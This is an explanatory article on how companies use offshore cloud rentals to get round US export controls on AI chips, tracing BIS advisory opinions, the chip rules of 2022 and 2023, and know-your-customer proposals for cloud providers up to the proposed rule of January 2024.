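# Avoiding location-based AI rules through cloud hosting, and the customer identity checks proposed in response

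## How rules attach to places, and why cloud computing makes that hard

Many rules on artificial intelligence (AI) depend on place. A country's rules may cover a company because it is based there, has customers there, or keeps its computers there. Cloud computing, which means renting computers over a network, lets a company choose some of these places and disguise others, so a rule that depends on one of them is often easy to avoid. Lawyers call this regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that a stricter rule does not apply, without changing the substance of the activity. Some governments have responded by tying their rules to facts that are harder to change, such as who owns a company. Another proposed response would require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks already must.

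The problem is most pressing for the specialised chips that companies use to train and run advanced AI. The United States restricts their export to China, but an engineer in Shanghai can still use a chip in a Malaysian data centre remotely. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule on this. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". A third country here is one that hosts the servers or the provider but neither makes the rule nor is its target.

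### Arbitrage, violation and relocation

Regulatory arbitrage began as a term of finance. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, returns to his 1997 definition, which covers financial transactions designed to profit from differences between laws. Victor Fleischer's 2010 definition covers any deal whose structure exploits a "gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment". Under that definition, arbitrage is possible within a single country's law if the law treats two equivalent things differently. In their review of the legal literature, Minto et al. report a related point from Turk, that an activity can escape a rule by crossing the boundary of a definition or the boundary of a jurisdiction. Renting chips abroad can cross both boundaries, because the chips are in Malaysia rather than China and the company rents them instead of importing them.

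Partnoy's main point is that this kind of gap does not close by itself. If the same good sells at two prices in an ordinary market, traders buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one until the prices meet. Suppose instead that a bank holds a $100 share, and capital rules add $1 to the cost of holding it but only 50 cents to the cost of holding an equivalent derivative. Trading cannot remove this difference because it comes from the rule, and only a political decision can change the rule. By the same reasoning, renting chips abroad should stay attractive for as long as importing them needs a licence and renting them does not.

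Regulatory arbitrage differs from plain violation. Someone who smuggles a chip into China, or signs a false statement about its destination, is subject to the rule and breaks it. *The Economic, Legal and Social Dimension of Regulatory Arbitrage*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, describes arbitrage as formal compliance that violates the spirit of the rules. Arbitrage also differs from real relocation, in which a company moves its managers, staff and business to another country and comes under that country's law. The line between the two is blurry, and Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in an article for the magazine *ProMarket*, count it as arbitrage when an AI company shifts operations to the United States in search of lighter rules. Under the narrower definition, which excludes real relocation, a move is arbitrage if the same team goes on serving the same customers and only the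 address on the contract changes.

Scholars often call regulatory arbitrage "perfectly legal". Partnoy thinks they should instead ask, among other things, whether the people behind an arrangement reasonably believed that it should receive the lighter treatment. That question works well for a sham, but it is harder to apply to a company that rents computing capacity in Malaysia partly because it cannot import chips and partly because capacity is available there. The legal status of such deals is also less settled than "perfectly legal" suggests. Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that what BIS now asserts about earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely is contestable.

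### The connecting factors

A connecting factor is the fact that brings someone under a rule. Companies can change some of these facts cheaply and others only at ruinous cost. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) argue in *AI regulation* that a business that depends on large physical assets inside a country can hardly escape that country's law, because the state can seize the assets, whereas a business that delivers over the internet can move the regulated activity elsewhere and keep its customers. In their example, Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where the fair-use defence protected it. European readers could still use the service, although scanning the books in Europe might have infringed copyright there.

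Six factors matter for AI rules:

- Place of establishment is where a company has its registered seat or its offices. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American companies must hand over data on a warrant or subpoena wherever the server is, which would include an AI company's store of chats. A new subsidiary costs little more than registration and legal fees, but moving a real head office means moving the people in it.
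- Server location is where the machines stand. A US licence requirement for shipping AI chips to Malaysia depends on it. A tenant changes it by choosing another data centre from a list. The owner of the building is stuck.
- User location is where the person at the keyboard sits. An AI company that closes its chatbot to people in certain countries relies on it. Moving a team of engineers abroad means visas, housing and probably higher pay, while appearing to have moved costs a few dollars a month.
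- The place where the output is used can matter even if everything else is elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act can bind a provider anywhere in the world if its system has an impact on the EU market. The way out is to give up European customers, and Apple and Meta have both held back AI models from Europe, citing regulatory uncertainty.
- Ownership means who ultimately controls the company. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to an entity with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the entity itself is somewhere else. BIS introduced this headquarters test in November 2023. It also covers Macau and the other countries in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. To change this factor the owners must sell the company or move its headquarters.
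- Nationality is the citizenship of the people involved. A developer might, for instance, bar a listed country's citizens from a model wherever they live. Individuals can seldom change it, though a company can hire other people.

Server location is cheap for a tenant to change, but officials can check it fairly easily. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the legal research institute LawAI, mentions the crossing of a border by a chip shipment as something relatively easy to verify, and an inspector can walk into a data centre and count the racks. Nobody can read a tenant's ultimate parent off a rack. So a government that moves from server location to ownership gets a rule that is much harder to avoid by honest means, and takes on a harder job of finding out the facts. (User location is the worst of both: cheap to fake and hard to check.)

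### What a cloud provider can and cannot see

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides the usual definition. It defines cloud computing as on-demand access, over a network, to a shared pool of computing resources, and distinguishes three levels of service. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents raw machines and installs whatever software it likes, such as its own model-training program. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also manages the operating system and supplies tools, and the customer builds applications on top. Software as a service (SaaS) is finished software used over the internet, such as a chatbot. These levels matter for AI rules because they differ in how much the provider knows about what its machines are being used for. An IaaS provider meters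 the machines closely enough to bill for them, but the customer controls everything that runs on them, and the provider may not know whether the customer is running a weather forecast or training a new language model.

Large providers group their data centres into regions, and the customer picks one when ordering. Mell and Grance write of a "sense of location independence" in that customers generally do not know exactly where their work runs, although they may be able to specify a country, a state or a data centre. Mell and Grance also list self-service as an essential characteristic of cloud computing. A customer can order capacity without dealing with anyone at the provider, so the provider may know little about the customer beyond a means of payment and an email address.

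Distance hardly hinders the use of a remote data centre. A signal can travel the 3,800 or so kilometres from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur and back in about a tenth of a second or less. A training run may last for weeks, during which the engineers send short commands and read the results. Large training datasets take longer to move, but a company can often move them once and leave them there.

The provider does see a network address, the number to which its computers send replies. Internet companies hold known blocks of these numbers, so a provider can estimate the user's country from the address, a method called IP geolocation. The estimate can be wrong. If the user connects through a virtual private network (VPN) or proxy, the provider sees the address of that relay instead. *The Internet As A Source Of Regulatory Arbitrage* (Froomkin, 1996) explains the principle using email. Each relay replaces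 the sender's details with its own, and if a sender uses encryption and a chain of relays in several countries, the recipient can trace the message only if every operator has kept logs and hands them over. Many uses of VPNs are innocent; an office in Shanghai, for example, may send all its traffic through the company's network in Singapore for security reasons. But a VPN does not change where the user is. Using one to defeat a rule about user location is therefore closer to using false papers than to arbitrage, which involves a real change, such as moving the server location by choosing a Malaysian data centre.

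Cloud capacity can also pass through resellers, who rent it from a provider and rent it out to others. The provider knows the reseller, but only the reseller knows the next customer, who may be another reseller.

Froomkin thought that connection to the internet would make censorship and limits on exporting information nearly impossible to enforce, and he mostly welcomed this. His argument concerned messages, which anyone can copy and send by another route. Computing power, by contrast, depends on chips that someone has to buy, supply with electricity and house in a building with a street address. *Mapping AI Policy* gives this as a reason for regulating AI through its infrastructure. Ordinary enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within a court's reach. When users are foreign or anonymous, a government can still act on the relatively few companies that control the machines.

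Know-your-customer (KYC) duties, which come from banking, require a business to establish who a customer is before or while serving them. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed such a duty for anyone who gives others access to large amounts of computing power, which mostly means cloud companies. At the time, US cloud providers had no obligation to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim also saw renting as easier for a government to control than exporting, because a provider already knows how much each customer uses and can limit or end their access at any moment, while an exported chip can't be recalled. To use that control, the provider has to know which customer to cut off. A version of the idea has since entered US export licensing. Under conditions published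 in the Federal Register in January 2026, recipients of certain chips exported to China must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

A know-your-customer (KYC) check does not by itself prohibit any transaction. If the law allows a Chinese-owned company to rent cloud computing, a provider can keep serving that company after learning who owns it.

### A company in Shanghai with chips in Malaysia

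Suppose a company headquartered in Shanghai has a Singapore subsidiary that rents 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips from a Malaysian operator, in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers, all Chinese citizens, log in from Shanghai. US export rules measure a chip's computing power as total processing performance (TPP), which officials can add up over many chips. The 1,000 H100s have a combined TPP of roughly 15.8 million, above the 12 million threshold that Morrison Foerster report for the November 2026 rule.

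| Connecting factor | In this case | Whose rules it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's place of establishment | Malaysian operator | Malaysia's |
| Customer's place of establishment | Singapore subsidiary | Singapore's |
| Server location | Malaysian data centre | Malaysia's, and US rules on shipping chips to Malaysia |
| User location | Shanghai | China's, and foreign rules on users in China |
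| Place where the output is used | Wherever the company uses or sells its model | China's for Chinese customers, the EU's for European ones |
| Ownership | Parent company in Shanghai | China's, and US rules on companies with a Chinese parent |
| Nationality | Chinese engineers | China's, and foreign rules on Chinese citizens |

Apart from the chipmaker, this arrangement involves no American company, user or server. But BIS claims authority over advanced American chips anywhere in the world, so the hardware's origin is also a connecting factor, which the company can change only by using other hardware. However, US export law long covered shipping a chip but not renting one, and the Shanghai company never takes delivery of any hardware.

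The Malaysian operator has accurate records of a contract with a Singapore company, payments from a Singapore bank and, if the engineers connect through the subsidiary's network, Singapore network addresses. It would learn of the parent in Shanghai only by asking who owns its customer. If Washington tightened its rules for Malaysia alone, the subsidiary could rent in another country once its contract ran out. If Washington tightened them for Singapore, the parent could set up a subsidiary elsewhere. A rule about the ultimate parent would still apply after both moves, but in practice it would have to bind the exporter or the operator, because an American court has little power over a company in Shanghai.

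### Why governments extend their reach, and what it costs them

Lancieri and colleagues describe this contest as a game in three steps. A government first regulates conduct on its own territory, where it has police and information. Companies then comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity abroad, hoping to keep supplying the same customers. If they move, the government either accepts this or extends its rule to conduct abroad. The United States extended its rule through the CLOUD Act. After an appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails from its European data centres, Congress passed the Act, which made the place of storage irrelevant.

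Most governments would extend their rules beyond their borders if doing so had no drawbacks. But other governments have rules too, and a company under several overlapping regimes has to learn them all and perhaps build a separate product for each region. It also loses economies of scale. The article's main claim is that governments therefore face a trade-off: narrower, more territorial rules increase the risk of arbitrage, while rules that reach further increase the risk of fragmentation. Third countries make this trade-off worse because they can profit from being lenient. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other EU countries bore part of the cost. An article from United Nations University likewise argues that fragmented governance encourages arbitrage by AI developers.

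National rules can remain separate with some leakage tolerated, be harmonised by agreement, give way to one strict regime that companies adopt everywhere, or fragment outright. The third outcome is called the "Brussels effect", as when Apple moved its phones to USB-C chargers worldwide after an EU mandate. For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect mostly fragmentation, because governments regard AI as a matter of national security and will not leave the rules to a rival. But fragmentation is expensive, so they also expect like-minded countries to form clubs with common rules, partly to recover scale and partly to make isolation more costly for adversaries such as China.

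The argument is stylised and its cases are well chosen, but it doesn't measure how often companies evade the rules. Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is relatively rare, partly because companies foresee the government's next move. One of the article's premises has also become less convincing. It treats the shortage of chips as easier to solve than the shortage of training data, yet the US rules of 2026 are about chips.

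The model also fits export controls less well than consumer protection. In the model, a government typically protects its own citizens from a product and can threaten to shut the seller out of its market. The company in Shanghai may sell nothing in the United States, so that threat would have no effect, and American leverage comes entirely from the supply of chips. If the rules become too tight, the company can look for computing power that does not depend on American hardware. One reason Egan and Heim gave against a blanket ban on Chinese access to US chips through the cloud was that American providers and chipmakers would lose market share while China concentrated on building its own capacity or found access elsewhere.

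## 2009 to 2023: US export law covers shipping a chip but not renting it

The Shanghai company in the earlier example can rent chips it could not import largely because of how BIS answered a cloud provider's letter in January 2009. The answer, which did not concern AI, depended on what counts as an export under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules BIS enforces for goods, software and know-how with both civil and military uses.

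### Exports, re-exports and transfers

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. An item can be a commodity such as a chip, software, or "technology", which here means technical information such as a design or a non-public manual. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export". BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a re-export as a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country.

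The definition of an in-country transfer might seem to cover renting. If a Malaysian operator lets a company in Shanghai use its chips, hasn't the end user changed? BIS did not apply the definition that way in these years, and its remarks on repairs in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) suggest a reason. Sending a machine to a repair shop is a transfer, because the shop takes the machine and uses it for a purpose of its own. If the repairer comes to the owner's premises and the owner keeps possession and control, there is no transfer. A remote tenant is more like the visiting repairer, since the operator never gives up the chip. (BIS was not writing about cloud computing there, so this is only an analogy.)

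### The advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

In October 2008, a cloud provider wrote to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that its customers stored data or ran programs on its machines over the internet, and that it could not see which applications they ran. BIS (2009) replied that supplying computing capacity is a service and falls outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

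The provider had also asked who exports the results when a foreign customer downloads them. Under the EAR, the exporter is a person in the United States who controls the sending of an item and receives the main benefit of the transaction. BIS reasoned that the provider is in the United States but the benefit goes to the customer, who is not. So unless the provider acts as the customer's agent, nobody is the exporter. Lawyers usually summarised the opinion as making the customer responsible, which is right for an American customer but not for one in Shanghai. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) gives an example with an American customer. If a US company puts controlled data on a US cloud and someone in India downloads it, the government would probably pursue the US company.

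Export controls still applied to some of what cloud providers do. Sending a customer software, manuals or advice on using the system is an export unless the material is publicly available. An American also needs a licence for any service that they know will directly help a missile programme in certain countries, or a chemical or biological weapons programme anywhere. Knowing includes being aware that such help is highly probable, but a provider that cannot see what its customers run will seldom be aware of this. BIS added that Treasury sanctions might apply separately.

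The opinion also addressed an existing rule that restricted remote use. Some exporters shipped powerful computers abroad under a license exception that required them to keep nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from getting access, "either physically or computationally". BIS decided that this condition did not apply to a cloud that spreads work over many machines, because nobody can tell which machine a given user has reached. That reasoning suited the clouds of 2008 but is weaker for a modern AI cluster, where a tenant typically reserves particular machines for weeks. The condition also shows that BIS could limit remote use by attaching terms to the hardware when it was exported, without treating the rental itself as an export.

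In January 2011 BIS considered whether a cloud provider makes a deemed export when it employs a foreign computer administrator in the United States. Administrators can often see customers' files, which may contain controlled technology. BIS concluded that the provider does not make a deemed export, because a provider that is not the exporter cannot be the deemed exporter either. Nixon Peabody thought this was hard to reconcile with the concept of a deemed export, which exists to cover disclosures where nothing crosses a border, and warned customers that they probably bore the risk. According to LexisNexis' *Exporting Data to a Cloud Could Mean Importing Trouble* (2013), BIS did not address releases of controlled technology to the provider's other foreign employees.

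BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014) extended the reasoning from raw computing capacity to finished software. A company had asked about online stores whose customers use an application on the server instead of downloading it. BIS found no export of software, because the foreign user only sends data in and gets processed data back, though it said there might be an export of technology. The company also asked about certain encryption software that foreign governments outside a list of favoured countries could not receive under the usual exception. BIS answered that those governments could use it on an American server without a licence. A seller could even export the software to a private company abroad to set up such a store there, and a government that used the store would not be receiving a re-export. This is very close to offshore rental, because a licensable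 item sits lawfully in a third country and a customer who could not have received it uses it remotely.

DeButts (2014), a lawyer, wrote that the three opinions together gave a complete account of how companies could deliver cloud services across borders without export authorisation. BIS did not withdraw the opinions when it began restricting exports of AI chips.

### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

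On 7 October 2022 BIS announced that, from 21 October, companies would need licences to send advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China and Macau. The controls also cover foreign-made chips if their makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. The rule applied to chips that passed 4,800 on a measure of computing power and could exchange data with other chips at a high enough rate. The measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold. The H100 scores more than three times as much.

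BIS said it wanted to keep China from using these chips for weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance. A separate part of the rule restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers, which BIS defined by their total speed within a limited physical space. A commenter pointed out that a Chinese user could avoid this restriction by using computers in other countries, possibly including the United States, and asked whether the opinions of 2009 and 2011 still applied. BIS answered a year later, in the rule of October 2023, that it was "also concerned" and was still considering how to respond. It asked cloud providers for comments, including on know-your-customer requirements, but did not restrict rentals.

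The 2023 rule, most of which took effect on 17 November, changed which chips needed a licence. BIS renamed the measure total processing performance (TPP), dropped the data-transfer condition and kept the 4,800 threshold. It also added a test of performance density, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without that test, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip scoring 4,800 with three unrestricted ones scoring 1,600 each. Under the new rule, a data-centre chip scoring 1,600 falls into the strictest tier if its density is 5.92 or more, which means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less. For some less powerful chips, the seller could notify BIS in advance instead of applying for a licence.

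BIS also extended the controls beyond China and Macau to the other arms-embargoed countries and to a wider group where it feared diversion. It expected to refuse licences for the embargoed countries and generally to grant them for the wider group. Malaysia was in none of these groups.

The headquarters test comes from the same rule. BIS had seen credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, and that they were "accessing and operating datacenters" outside China. The test considered where a buyer's ultimate parent was located, regardless of where the chips were going. But it still applied only to exports, re-exports and transfers of the chips, so it covered the purchases but not the use of data centres abroad.

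For the Shanghai company, assuming that it is not on a US blacklist and that nobody plans to smuggle the chips into China, the rules as lawyers then generally read them worked out like this:

| What the company does | From October 2022 | From November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Imports H100s into Shanghai | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Has its Singapore subsidiary buy H100s for a Malaysian data centre | No licence | Licence needed |
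| Has the subsidiary rent H100s from a Malaysian operator | No licence | No licence |
| Rents H100s in Virginia | No licence | No licence |

A chip that stays in the United States is never exported, so even a Chinese-owned data centre there could buy restricted chips. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, a May 2023 analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of an Alibaba data centre in Virginia. The headquarters test did not prevent such purchases, because it too applied only to exports.

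BIS stayed with physical delivery partly because nearly all its tools work that way. CSET explains that the EAR can restrict a type of item, a use or a user, but that in each case the rule applies to someone who supplies goods, software or technology. Because BIS had classed cloud computing as a service in 2009, the only tool it had left was its power over "US persons". These are American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, American companies, and anyone located in the United States. BIS can forbid them to support certain activities even where no controlled item moves. CSET thought that BIS could arguably use this power against cloud sales to China, but BIS had not done so.

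### The first reported rentals

The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company, was renting access to Nvidia A100s. According to Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*, which quotes the report, this information came from two staff members. The United States had blacklisted iFlytek in 2019, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it American chips. According to *Loopholes Help Chinese Companies Get US Chips*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, an unnamed American company was at the time offering A100s to Chinese customers over the cloud because its lawyers believed the export controls did not apply. An executive at a cloud provider in Shenzhen said that many customers had approached it through shell companies.

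The iFlytek case became the standard example of the cloud loophole, but it may not have involved a foreign data centre. CSET noted that the reporting did not show that the provider was outside China. Data centres in China still had chips bought before October 2022, along with some smuggled ones, and in July 2023 anyone could rent A100s from Alibaba's cloud at competitive prices. If iFlytek rented chips like these, the export rule had come too late for them, and a ban on American cloud services would have made no difference.

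Later reports describe better examples of the loophole. In June 2024 The Information reported that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was renting advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle inside the United States. That August, Reuters found that state-linked Chinese organisations were using cloud services from Amazon and its rivals to access restricted chips and AI services. TechRadar's *Chinese firms are gaining access to top US technology and AI* summarises the Reuters report, and Digital Watch's *Amazon and rivals supply Chinese firms with US tech* adds that Chinese universities had sought Microsoft's cloud for AI projects. Amazon said it complied with the law, which is probably true. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Breaking the Circuit* (2024) reports that users of American clouds include organisations with military ties, but it calls iFlytek's rental legal.

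These reports are decent evidence that Chinese organisations had access to restricted chips, but poor evidence of how many they used. A university that rents a few chips for a research project and a company that trains a leading model on thousands both count as a Chinese organisation using a restricted chip. Estimates of the quantities came later.

### Ban the rentals, or keep control of them?

By June 2023, BIS was considering limits on cloud services for Chinese customers, according to news reports cited by Akin (2023). On 17 July, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House introduced the *Closing Loopholes for the Overseas Use and Development of Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), or CLOUD AI Act, to require such limits. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to bar US persons and American subsidiaries from supporting the remote use of restricted chips by any entity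 "located in" China or Macau.

Under that wording, a provider could have argued that the ban did not cover the Shanghai company's Singapore subsidiary, because it is located in Singapore. The Malaysian operator might also have fallen outside it, because it is not American. Congress never passed the bill, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes the same basic case, calling it logically inconsistent to restrict the sale of chips while allowing remote access to their computing power.

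Researchers had argued against a general ban before the House bill appeared. CSET objected mostly because it thought a ban wouldn't work. No other country had an equivalent of the US-persons power, so a foreign provider could take Americans off its China sales team and continue selling to Chinese customers. The second part of CSET's analysis gives the example of a French company's data centre in Indonesia, where the United States could not regulate a sale if no American took part in it. Providers also had no duty to check where their customers were, and BIS could penalise them only if it later showed that they had known. CSET preferred limits aimed at Chinese military, security and intelligence users. Congress had widened BIS's powers over support for such users in December 2022. But CSET conceded that it is nearly impossible to be sure that a Chinese company is purely commercial, which seems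 like a serious problem for a targeted rule.

CSET also doubted that a ban would be worthwhile. Its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, a submission to BIS, expected little benefit while the gap between the chips available in China and elsewhere stayed small. It cited the same risks of lost business and a more self-sufficient China that Egan and Heim raised, and added that the United States would see less of what Chinese developers were doing. The case against a ban weakens as the gap grows, because a ban then denies Chinese companies more and they have more reason to rent abroad, as CSET predicted.

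The case for regulating chip rentals instead of banning them is that a provider keeps control of a chip it rents out. Schneider, Fist and Heim (2023), in *How to Enforce The Chip Ban*, first published in Foreign Policy in June, accepted that using a chip through the cloud differs little in practice from using it directly. They still thought a blanket ban made sense only for shipped chips, because nobody can control who uses a chip once it is overseas. A rented chip stays in the United States, and the provider can treat one user differently from another. They proposed identity checks that would be strictest for customers renting thousands of restricted chips at once. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, made a similar case to BIS that December, following their know-your-customer proposal.

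If this is right, it answers the charge of inconsistency, since the government would have a good reason to treat shipping chips and renting them differently. But the argument depends partly on the chips being within the American government's reach, which is true of Oracle's machines in the United States and mostly untrue of a Malaysian operator's. Schneider and colleagues acknowledged that Chinese customers could turn to foreign providers. For Chinese-owned clouds outside China that refused to cooperate, they suggested attaching conditions to the chips before export.

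The other assumption is that a provider can cut a customer off in time. Suppose a company rents 2,000 chips for two months, trains a model, and copies it to its own computers. The model is a file of numbers called weights. With 70 billion weights at two bytes each, the file is 140 gigabytes, which takes about 20 minutes to download over a one-gigabit connection. If the provider discovers a week later that the customer works for the Chinese military, it can close the account, but it can't get the model back. Under the reasoning of 2009, the provider was not even the exporter of the file. Stopping the run halfway only partly helps, because developers save copies of a model during training, and the customer could resume from the latest copy on other machines.

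A finished training run is as hard to recall as a shipped chip, but the loss is smaller. An exported chip can train models for years, while a customer who loses access after one run has only one model, which will probably be out of date within a year or two. After training, answering millions of users' questions still takes a steady supply of chips, so a company that rents them has to find others as soon as the provider cuts it off.

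The earlier a provider learns who the customer is, the more it can prevent. Schneider and colleagues point out that the most worrying uses need thousands of chips running for weeks, so a provider has some time to notice a large run before it finishes. They give no example of a provider stopping one.

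## 2021 to 2024: proposals to make cloud providers identify their customers

The first American plan to make cloud providers identify their customers was aimed at foreign hackers, not AI. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, because hackers were renting American servers and disappearing before investigators could identify them. The idea of similar checks for companies that train AI models came later, and checks suited to one purpose never suited the other very well, because a hacker may need one cheap server for an afternoon, while a company training a large model needs thousands of chips for weeks and usually has to negotiate for them.

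### Executive Order 13984 and the comments of 2021

According to the proposed rule that eventually followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), these hackers use rented American machines to steal data, spy and threaten critical infrastructure, then quickly move to other rented machines. An investigator with a court order can demand the provider's records, but they may contain little of use. If the hacker rented through a foreign reseller, there may be no records.

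Trump ordered the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records about them. The Secretary would also be able to ban or restrict accounts. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president, during a declared national emergency, regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Because it did not rely on export law, BIS's 2009 classification of cloud computing as a service did not affect it.

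In September 2021 the Commerce Department published an advance notice asking for views before it drafted a rule, and received 21 comments. Providers' existing practices varied, but they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. Commenters generally supported checking identities, though some predicted that hackers would get round the checks. Most expected substantial costs. Some warned that foreign customers would leave for foreign clouds if the Department started banning accounts. Those who addressed foreign subsidiaries argued that the rules should not cover them, because that would go beyond the order. The Department later accepted this argument, with large consequences for AI chips.

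### Egan and Heim's scheme for the largest customers

The Department had still not proposed a rule in October 2023, when Egan and Heim published the know-your-customer (KYC) scheme described earlier. They wanted to build it on Order 13984, with light checks for all IaaS customers and thorough checks for those using enough computing power to train a leading model.

Egan and Heim proposed measuring a customer's computing use in total operations, because a provider can work out the figure from its own bills. An H100 chip is rated at about 10^15 operations a second, or up to 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. A customer who rents 1,000 of them for 90 days uses 2.16 million chip-hours, or at most about 7.7 × 10^24 operations. They suggested an initial threshold at the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. By outside estimates, GPT-4's training took around 2 × 10^25 operations, which 1,000 H100s would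 reach after about eight months at full speed. The provider would get warnings when a customer reached, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and would have to cut off anyone who crossed it without passing the checks.

A customer near the threshold would have to supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and the identities of its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), and say in general terms what the computing power was for. The provider would verify the identities against government registers, keep records and report "high-risk" customers to the government. Possible warning signs included network addresses in a country of concern, large flows of data to or from one, funding from an unclear source, and a request for much more computing power than current leading models need. Egan and Heim also wanted to require a licence to supply this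 much computing power to companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. The Shanghai company in the earlier example is not on the list, so a provider would probably have reported it and continued to serve it.

Egan and Heim took both their model and some warnings from banking. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that is now a crime in itself. An AI developer could likewise divide its work among several accounts or providers. A single provider can look for linked accounts, but providers would have to share information to find a customer who has spread work across several of them, and that might breach antitrust law. Banks also largely ignored their reporting duty for more than a decade, until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Both reporting and evasion by customers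 then rose sharply.

Egan and Heim acknowledged another weakness of a threshold on total use. The provider can count chip-hours but often can't tell whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one for users. A popular chatbot could exceed the threshold without its owner having trained anything. Egan and Heim thought that the type of cluster and how its chips are connected would usually give a good indication of which the customer was doing, and that the provider could ask further questions without looking at the customer's data.

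They also took seriously the risk of regulatory arbitrage, since customers who valued privacy could move to providers in countries with lighter rules if only the United States checked customers. They proposed an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fail to meet them. The United States would start with persuasion, but could ultimately threaten to withhold chips. That threat is the only part of the scheme that would put real pressure on a reluctant provider in Malaysia.

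### Executive Order 14110 joins the two ideas

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which added two duties for US cloud providers to the 2021 plan. Providers would have to report to the Commerce Department when a foreign person used their machines to train a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. They would also have to make their foreign resellers verify customers and pass on the same kind of report.

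Like Egan and Heim's scheme, the new duties gave special treatment to very large training runs, but they applied only to foreigners and were tied to hacking. Biden left the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models were dangerous enough to report. Until the Secretary did so, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations in a single data centre whose cluster could perform at least 10^20 operations a second.

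That threshold would not have covered the Shanghai company. Its 1,000 H100s can perform about 10^18 operations a second, a hundredth of the speed required for a cluster to qualify. Even at full speed, they would need more than three years to perform 10^26 operations, and real training runs are slower.

### The proposed rule of 29 January 2024

BIS combined the two orders in one proposal. It would have required each US provider to run a written customer identification program (BIS's name for the KYC procedure) and certify it to the Department every year.

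The proposal would have applied to US IaaS providers, meaning any "US person" offering an IaaS product, including American resellers. "US person" had much the same meaning as in export law and included American companies' foreign branches, but BIS stated that US providers' foreign subsidiaries did not count. This is odd from the point of view of chip controls, because a Chinese-owned company running a data centre in Virginia would have had to check its foreign customers, while a Malaysian company wholly owned by an American cloud provider would not.

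IaaS was defined broadly, as any service that provides basic computing resources on which customers can run software that is not "predefined". An ordinary chatbot would fall outside this definition. But BIS said it would include proxy services, so some companies that help users hide their location would have had to ask those users for their names and addresses.

The proposed rule required providers to collect at least a foreign customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number, and the IP addresses used to reach the account, with the time of each access. The address requirement also covered the places from which the customer would use the service, so a Singapore subsidiary answering truthfully would have had to list Shanghai if it planned to use the service from there. BIS left out national identification numbers after commenters objected to the burden.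 Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

These records would normally have stayed with the provider. The Department would have received a description of the checking procedure and figures on customers the provider could not verify. Law-enforcement agencies would have had to request a particular customer's details.

If the customer was a company, the proposal also required the provider to identify the company's beneficial owners. BIS defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25 percent of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. BIS asked for comments on what "substantial control" should mean.

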